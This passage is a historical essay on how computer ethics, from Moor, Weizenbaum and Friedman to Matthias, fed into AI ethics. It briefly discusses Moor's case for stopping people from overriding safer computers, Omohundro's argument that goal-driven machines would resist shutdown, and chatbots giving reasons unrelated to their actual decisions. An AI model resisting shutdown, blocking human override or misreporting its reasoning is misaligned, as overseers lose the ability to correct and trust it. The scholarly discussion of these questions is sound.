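Maner is right that "vacuum" is often the wrong word. Moor himself asks whether a supervisor may read an employee's email. The employer may read it if email is like a letter on company stationery, but not if it is like a private phone call, so the employer has two rules and doesn't know which to follow. Moor's definition allows for this, because it includes cases where existing policies merely "seem inadequate". Deciding what email most resembles would settle the question. But such conceptual work does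 little to resolve a dispute over a website that is legal in the United States and illegal in China, because both governments know what the site is and disagree about what to allow.

The Dutch philosopher Philip Brey makes a more serious objection in *Method in Computer Ethics* (2000), arguing that Moor starts from problems people have already noticed. Many computer systems seem morally neutral only because they are too complex or little known, so nobody complains that a rule is missing. Brey wants researchers to look for these hidden moral features, an approach he calls disclosive computer ethics. They might start with a loose, common-sense idea of privacy and study whether search engines tend to undermine it. Moral theory can come later, because anyone who rejected a particular theory could dismiss findings that depended on it. The work also needs computer scientists and social scientists,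 since philosophers alone may not understand the systems.

Moor's examples of SABRE and the Three Mile Island simulator show that he knew about hidden moral features. But he defines a basic problem in computer ethics as one where people are uncertain what to do, and a travel agent who trusted SABRE's suggestions had no such uncertainty. Brey's criticism therefore applies to Moor's definition more than to his practice. Brey's own method would also miss harms that a society does not yet recognize, because he prefers to study values with broad support, such as justice, autonomy, democracy and privacy.

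### ELIZA and Weizenbaum's limits

Moor ends the 1985 paper by saying that people must decide when to trust computers. Weizenbaum had already taken a stricter position in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), arguing that people should keep some tasks for themselves even if computers can do them.

He reached this view partly because of ELIZA, a program he wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. ELIZA held typed conversations by looking for keywords and applying a stock rule to each. If someone typed that her brother ignored her, the program could pick out "brother" and ask her to say more about her family. If it found no keyword, it could fall back on a remark like "Please go on". Weizenbaum gave it the part of a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can seem ignorant without arousing suspicion. In remarks quoted in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he says a psychiatrist can ask about San Francisco's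 fishing fleet without anyone wondering why such a smart man knows nothing about it.

People took the program far more seriously than he expected. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges. According to a University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Joseph Weizenbaum*, he was also shocked that some people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding natural language, and that therapists suggested automating therapy. One of these therapists was the American psychiatrist Kenneth Colby. In a passage quoted by Datamuseum.dk, a Danish computing museum, Weizenbaum writes that he had thought a helper must "participate in the other's experience of those problems" and come to understand them through empathy. He had not imagined that a practicing psychiatrist would replace this with "pure technique".

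Weizenbaum's book separates deciding from choosing. According to the Social Science Research Council's short summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computational activity that people can ultimately program. Choosing takes judgment, which includes emotions and other things that nobody can calculate. Weizenbaum thought computers should never make important decisions because they would always lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom.

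Weizenbaum could see "no way to put a bound" on a computer's intelligence, a statement of his own that he quotes in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976). But he argues that this intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns, because a computer learns about the world differently from a person who grows up among other people. He also feared that computer therapy would lead patients to see themselves as objects. He compares this to a surgeon who, after years of cutting and sewing, may come to see patients as objects, and eventually everyone else as well, including himself.

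These are separate arguments. If computers understood people perfectly, the argument about alien intelligence would fail, but patients might still come to see themselves as machines. The argument about self-image hardly applies to a program that helps a judge calculate damages, because the person in court need not think of it as a companion or a model for human life.

### McCarthy's review

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, wrote a hostile review of the book. Weizenbaum answers it point by point, and his account is naturally partisan. He says McCarthy repeatedly blamed the book's positions on "new left" politics and read it as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum denies that the book claims this, and the sentence about having no way to put a bound on computers' intelligence supports him.

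McCarthy and Weizenbaum did disagree about therapy. McCarthy argued that if a task is wrong in itself, nobody should do it, with or without a computer. But both men thought psychotherapy was sometimes worthwhile, so McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a machine that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but does the patient terrible harm. The comparison shows that a treatment can relieve symptoms and still harm the patient, but not that computer therapy does similar harm. Weizenbaum believes and fears that it does, but gives no evidence from patients. He also says he cannot see how such a system could cure anyone in a sufficiently broad sense of "cure". This makes his claim very hard to test, since a skeptic could always say that a contented patient was not really cured.

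McCarthy also objected to Weizenbaum's statement in the book that people who know who they are don't need to ask how to act. McCarthy found the sentence menacing and thought it would take a priesthood to apply it to particular cases. Weizenbaum answered that he meant the opposite, that people don't need experts to tell them what is right. But a hospital considering computer therapy does need some way to decide, and people who know who they are may disagree.

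Two other reviewers were kinder, though they had some reason to resent an attack on artificial intelligence. The Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg and his colleague Bruce Buchanan had helped to build DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, called the book a mosaic of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading". Buchanan (1976), in a review with the same title, thought even readers who already understood computers could benefit from "the challenge to sharpen our moral criteria".

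### Moor's test of competence

Moor (1979) takes up Weizenbaum's question in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, using DENDRAL as evidence. He starts by arguing that computers can make decisions at all. He regards Samuel's checkers program as a clear case because it evaluates its options before selecting a move. He argues that it doesn't matter that the program is not conscious, because people often make complex decisions in traffic while thinking about something else.

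How well computers make decisions is an empirical question. A record of correct decisions is enough to judge them when the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, but people also need to examine the reasons when the standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays. Moor's example is MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections and could explain its conclusions. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

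This is the basis of his reply to Weizenbaum, who had written that computers might reach "correct" legal or psychiatric decisions, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Moor answers that being an outsider is different from being incompetent. A visiting doctor may know more about a community's diseases than anyone who lives there, and a computer that has never had an infection may still be competent to treat one. If a computer could support its legal rulings with detailed precedents and an excellent theory of justice, Moor sees no reason to reject them in advance. This counters the argument about alien intelligence but doesn't address Weizenbaum's worry about self-image, which would remain even if every decision were correct.

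Moor goes on to reject three plausible rules:

- Computers should never make decisions that people want to make. But if a computer's diagnoses would save many more lives, patients' lives matter more than the satisfaction of deciding.
- Computers should never make decisions that people can make better. But it may be worth losing some competence to spare people dangerous or very boring work.
- Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. But if computers drove cars far more safely, and accidents soared whenever people intervened, it could be better to prevent them from intervening.

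Wiener's warning about machines that people cannot stop in time counts against the last of these answers. Moor's example assumes people already know that the computer drives more safely in every situation that matters, but an override is most valuable when they are wrong about that.

Moor argues that the only thing computers should never decide is what people's basic goals and values should be, or the priorities among them. Whether computers should make other decisions depends on their competence and the consequences. People also remain responsible for the computers they use. Moor imagines a company announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only worked out which employees have the least seniority. People must also keep asking how a computer has been shown to be competent and why using one is better in a particular situation.

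Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that people can keep to Moor's limit, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions. Moor's SABRE example partly supports her, since even the order of a list of flights favors somebody. But a program can contain values that people chose for it, as American Airlines did for SABRE.

Moor's rule is harder to follow when a program learns. Samuel's program adjusted its own scoring weights, which was harmless because winning was the only goal. A medical program that adjusted the weights it gave to longer life and less pain would be setting priorities among basic values. Moor thought his rule would restrict computers very little, because people rarely change their basic goals. But doctors and judges weigh those goals against each other every day, so the rule would keep computers out of much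 of the work that Weizenbaum wanted to reserve for people.

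## What AI ethics took from computer ethics

In the 1970s Moor and Weizenbaum asked which decisions people should leave to computers, and AI ethicists ask the same question today. They may have inherited it from computer ethics or arrived at it independently. Showing that they inherited it requires a link that can be checked, such as a person who worked in both fields, a journal that published both kinds of work, or a text that cites an earlier one.

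### From conferences to AI guidelines

In August 1991 Bynum and Maner held the National Conference on Computing and Values at Southern Connecticut State University, with National Science Foundation funding. According to Bynum's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 400 people came from 32 American states and seven other countries, and the organizers later sent teaching materials to hundreds of colleges. In 1995 Bynum and Simon Rogerson founded the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility at De Montfort University in England. They also organized ETHICOMP, the first computer ethics conference in Europe. The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven started another conference series, Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry (CEPE), in 1997, and the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in 1999.

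Three prominent computer ethicists later worked on guidance for AI:

- Floridi chaired the scientific committee of AI4People, a European project that published an ethical framework for AI in 2018. He also belonged to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which issued ethics guidelines in 2019.
- Van den Hoven belonged to the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, when it issued a statement on AI in 2018.
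- Gotterbarn chaired the task force that wrote the ACM's 2018 code of ethics, which tells computer professionals to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning.

Gotterbarn is the clearest direct link between the two fields, because he had also helped write the 1992 code that the new one replaced. Floridi's and van den Hoven's seats on European committees are weaker evidence of influence. The Commission's expert group had 52 members, so one computer ethicist could not determine the result.

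Floridi had more influence over AI4People, whose framework has five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. Explicability means that people can find out how an AI system works and who is accountable for it. The other four are standard principles of bioethics, which Floridi, a computer ethicist, brought into AI policy. None of the five depends on his own theory that everything that exists deserves some moral respect.

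The De Montfort centre is another link between the two fields. Stahl was working there when he compared their literatures in *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI towards an ethics of digital ecosystems* (2021). He also wrote a book on AI that drew on the EU research project SHERPA, according to SHERPA's *An ecosystem perspective on the ethics of AI and emerging digital technologies*.

Digital ethics was a small field. Müller writes that until about 2017 almost all its scholars worked at institutions marginal to mainstream philosophy. He says AI ethics became a field only recently, and dates its first conference to 2012. That conference was about the impacts of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and was not part of the ETHICOMP or CEPE series.

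### Bias in computer systems

In 1996 Batya Friedman, who studies how people interact with computers, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published "Bias in Computer Systems". They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favor of others. A program that makes random mistakes is therefore not biased, and neither is one that consistently refuses loans to people with a long record of not repaying them, provided that this is fair. They distinguish three kinds of bias:

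- Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who make the system. For example, a bank's program may mark down applicants from poor neighborhoods because the bank's staff always did.
- Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from how designers deal with them. If a screen has room for only a few flights, the airlines at the top of the list have an advantage.
- Emergent bias appears once people use the system, often because it has new users or society has changed. A cash machine with long written instructions puts many customers at a disadvantage if the bank moves it to an area where few people read that language.

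Friedman and Nissenbaum's work descends directly from computer ethics. They cite Moor as having already noticed the general problem in his 1985 paper, and also discuss SABRE. Nissenbaum had edited a computer ethics anthology with Johnson the year before.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still presents the three categories in its entry on algorithmic bias. But it also mentions other early work, including a "fairness index" that Jain and colleagues published in 1984. This index measures how evenly a system shares something, such as network capacity, among its users. If n users receive the amounts x₁ to xₙ, the index is

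(x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²)).

Equal shares score 1, while a split of 9 units and 1 unit between two users scores about 0.61. The index resembles later measures of algorithmic fairness, but it takes no account of who the users are or what they need, so research on discrimination seems unlikely to have developed from it.

### Value sensitive design

Brey (1998) complained that computer ethicists tended to take the design of computer systems for granted and asked only how people should use or regulate them. Friedman's value sensitive design addresses this by accounting for human values during a technology's design. Researchers who use the method work out which values are at stake and whom the system will affect, including people who never use it. They also study the people affected and examine how technical features support or hinder the values.

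In one project, Friedman and her colleagues studied cookies in the Mozilla web browser. They set out what informed consent requires, including disclosure, comprehension and a real opportunity to refuse. They compared existing browsers with these requirements, built a tool that made cookies more visible, and tested it with users. Moor had also concluded that websites should let visitors accept or refuse cookies, but he reached that conclusion by reflection, while Friedman's group could find out from users whether they understood what they were accepting.

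AI ethicists took up this method too. Stahl reports that various "by design" approaches, which build ethics into a system from the start, rest on the principles of value sensitive design. He also sees a danger in concentrating on the technology, because problems and remedies may lie elsewhere. Even a carefully designed program for monitoring employees may need a law limiting when employers can use it. The method also doesn't settle which value should take priority when two conflict, such as a patient's privacy and a researcher's need for data.

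### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a programmer at the University of Kassel who also worked in philosophy, gave AI ethics another standard term, "responsibility gap". *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines that learn during use can do harm for which nobody is justly responsible. Matthias starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does if it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. But a learning machine's behavior also depends on what happens to it after it leaves the factory, so the operator and manufacturer may both be unable to predict it.

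One of his examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting at great cost. Even if the manufacturer had proved mathematically that waiting times would eventually approach the minimum, it could not have predicted this delay. In another example, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child.

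Matthias thinks programmers have lost control gradually:

1. In an ordinary program, they can inspect and correct every instruction.
2. In an expert system, they can still read the rules, but may not know how the system will search through them.
3. In a neural network, the knowledge is in numerical weights that they cannot read directly, so they have to test the network's behavior.
4. In reinforcement learning, the system may go on learning by trial and error while it works, so some mistakes are unavoidable.

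Matthias is right that nobody can foresee each mistake a learning machine will make, but someone may still be responsible. The maker of the robot dog knows that the dog will try new ways of moving, and can limit its speed or warn parents. Owners of real dogs have similar duties, even though they can't predict when a dog will bite. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling elevators that learn without proper warnings, but adds that there may be no safe alternative.

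His example of a cancer-detection program is weaker still. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. Matthias says they cannot justly be blamed for the false alarms if everyone knew the program's limits. But the designers chose that balance, and a health service chose to use the program, so both can answer for their decisions.

The responsibility gap is real when everyone has taken reasonable care and the machine still does harm. Yet Matthias accepts that ordinary accidents can also be nobody's fault, and that society then shares the cost through taxes and insurance. Learning machines may make such accidents much more common, which would be a good reason to change how people pay for them.

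Lawmakers can fill part of this gap without deciding who is to blame. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. The injured child's family could therefore have a claim, but they would have to show a defect. The executive probably could not, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

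Matthias's link to computer ethics is the journal that published him, *Ethics and Information Technology*. He cites philosophers of responsibility and many engineers, but no computer ethicists. Nor does he cite Wiener, whose 1960 warning was also partly about learning machines, so the two works only resemble each other. Marino and Tamburrini (2006) took up the problem in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, published in another of the field's journals, the *International Review of Information Ethics*. They treated it partly as a question of what policy to adopt when nobody can fully predict or explain a robot's behavior.

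The term later spread well beyond these journals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarizes Matthias's argument, and *AI and the connectionist paradigm*, a page from the German bioethics center DRZE, refers readers to his paper. The Irish Times (2023) describes a lively debate about the gap and quotes the philosopher John Danaher, who called Matthias's paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal". That journal, van den Hoven's, was one of the main ones in computer ethics, so Danaher's remark also suggests that outsiders had paid little attention to the field.

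### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In 2006 Moor turned to machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that themselves act ethically. He proposed four kinds of ethical agent, which Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, illustrates with examples:

- An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one.
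- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine that gives out the right amount is one.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in various situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent can also justify many of its judgments, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). A normal adult human is one.

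A machine can belong to more than one kind, and its effects can change. Some programs stored only the last two digits of the year, which was harmless until 2000, when they began to treat new dates as earlier than old ones.

Moor considers explicit agents the proper goal of machine ethics. He thinks a machine might do ethics without consciousness, just as a computer plays chess without it. To judge the machine's competence, he reuses the test from his 1979 paper, in which people examine its decisions and the reasons it gives. Here AI ethics draws directly on computer ethics, because Moor is extending his own earlier argument.

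But in 2007 Moor allowed computers a larger role than he had in 1979, when he said they should never decide people's basic values or the priorities among them. He suggested that robots might someday distribute disaster aid more fairly than people do, and might have to choose whom to help first. Robots that officials have told to help the most seriously injured first are only applying a human priority, but if they have to resolve a conflict between saving the most lives and helping the worst off, they are setting priorities themselves. Moor defined explicit agents as able to resolve such conflicts, so he needed either to relax his old rule or to explain where it still applied.

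Moor called explicit ethical robots "futuristic" in 2007. Today's chatbots can discuss moral principles and defend a judgment about almost any case, so they seem to meet much of his definition. But his test is less reliable for them, because a chatbot can give a persuasive reason that played no part in its decision.

Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether Moor's four categories are still useful to regulators, given the EU's AI Act and its liability rules. On their own, the categories are a poor guide to risk. The AI Act classifies many systems by what people use them for, and it treats software for screening job applicants as high-risk. Such software may be only an ethical impact agent, while a chatbot that can reason about ethics may be used only to recommend films.

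### Two claims of ancestry

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI and other technologies, gave its 2024 award to Moor, Friedman and Steve Omohundro. Moor had died that September. Omohundro is an AI researcher known for arguing that machines with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist being shut down. In *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024), Emilia Javorsky, director of the institute's Futures Program, says "we can trace" current debates about aligning technology with human values to these three people.

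This is an AI safety organization's account of its field's origins, and it goes further than the evidence supports. Friedman's work with Nissenbaum cites Moor, but the institute doesn't show that Omohundro learned anything from Moor or Friedman. Omohundro's questions about what a machine would do to reach its goals are closer to Wiener's than to Moor's or Friedman's. The award is better evidence that people in AI safety had come to value computer ethics by 2024 than that their field grew out of it.

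*Toward Ethical AIED* (Porayska-Pomsta and Holmes, 2022) describes how Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, returned to Wiener's warning about the purpose put into a machine. Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine maximizes it. If the objective is wrong, a more capable machine does more damage. His example is social media software that maximizes clicks. It can do this by showing people what they like, but also by making their tastes more extreme and so easier to predict.

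Russell took Wiener's warning directly from Wiener's text, not through computer ethics, which Maner had started independently of Wiener. Porayska-Pomsta and Holmes add that most AI practitioners missed the warning's significance until recent advances in machine learning. Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behavior. This approach owes more to AI research and economics than to Johnson's textbook.

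### What came from elsewhere

Stahl finds that the two fields share most of their topics. In 1985 the editor of the journal issue that contained Moor's paper expected the central question of computer ethics to be whether computers would replace people, especially in tasks that require judgment. AI ethicists have also inherited questions about privacy, security and work. Stahl thought the old arguments about owning software and data had partly died down, as services such as Netflix and iTunes satisfied both buyers and producers. Authors and artists have since begun suing companies for training AI on their work, which has reopened the question of what someone may copy.

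Shared topics are weak evidence that AI ethics grew out of computer ethics, because anyone who studies software that handles personal data will soon face questions about privacy. Stahl finds much larger differences in theory. Computer ethicists mostly argued from traditional theories about duty, consequences or character. AI ethicists rely heavily on lists of principles, an approach that dominates biomedical ethics. They also pay more attention to human rights and legislation, and less to turning computing into a profession. Industry and government play a larger part in AI ethics, and Stahl doubts their motives. He thinks the EU expert group used ethics to make people trust AI so that they would adopt it, which he calls "philosophically highly problematic".

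Bioethics is a major direct source of AI ethics, as AI4People's principles show. It also influenced computer ethics, which grew out of Maner's medical ethics course. AI ethics and computer ethics might resemble each other partly because both borrowed from medical ethics.

Researchers in machine learning added mathematical results that the older literature lacked. Suppose a court uses a program to flag defendants who are likely to commit another crime. In one group 50 of 100 defendants will reoffend, and in another 20 of 100. In both groups, the program flags 80% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend. It will wrongly flag 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not have reoffended (20%), but only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%).

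In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that this is unavoidable for any such program that makes mistakes, if the groups reoffend at different rates. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most. Friedman and Nissenbaum leave that decision open, because they define a biased system as unfair without specifying which error rates a fair one should equalize.

AI ethics also draws on social studies of technology. Winner argued in the 1970s and 1980s that the people who develop a technology gain the most from it, while those who are already disadvantaged are harmed the most. Müller says that researchers in this tradition had concerns much like those of computer ethicists but remained "oddly separate" from them. Their approach is now common in AI ethics. Mühlhoff (2025), for example, argues that the ethics of AI is inseparable from the industry that builds it,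 including how investors fund that industry and who works in it. A computer ethicist might ask whether a particular program is biased, while Mühlhoff would also ask who profits from it.

Stahl still concludes that AI ethics is to a significant degree a "continuation and extension" of computer ethics. He comes from the older field, so he may be inclined to see continuity. His comparison supports the weaker conclusion that computer ethics supplied some of the people and several important terms, while much of the theory and most of the political influence came from elsewhere.

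### Johnson's and Moor's predictions

At the 1999 ETHICOMP conference, Johnson predicted that computer ethics would eventually disappear. According to Bynum's report of her unpublished talk, which Müller quotes, she thought that once computers became part of everyday life, people would stop noticing them and so would no longer need a separate name for the moral problems they raise. Computer ethics would then become part of ordinary ethics.

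Moor replied in 2001 with an article subtitled "You Ain't Seen Nothin' Yet!" He agreed that computers might disappear into people's clothes, walls and cars, but he expected the ethical problems to multiply and people to keep calling them problems of computer ethics. He also expected computer ethics to change moral theory without replacing it, leaving it "recognizable but reconfigured".

Johnson was right about the name. Bynum's encyclopedia entry on computer ethics became "Computer and Information Ethics" in 2008, and Müller now prefers "digital ethics" because "computer ethics" draws attention to the machine, which people no longer see as a separate device. Moor was right that the problems would multiply, and they have not merged into ordinary ethics, since universities now have institutes for AI ethics. Moor's prediction about theory has also held up reasonably well. AI4People's framework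 is recognizably bioethics, with one principle added because people often cannot tell how an AI system reaches its decisions.

Of the two new names, "digital ethics" fits Johnson's prediction better, because it covers a whole way of life, including dating and reading the news. "AI ethics" fits Moor's better, because it again singles out a technology that people think needs special attention. Stahl expects the term "AI ethics" to fade as well, since "AI" already covers everything from particular machine-learning techniques to imagined machines with general intelligence.
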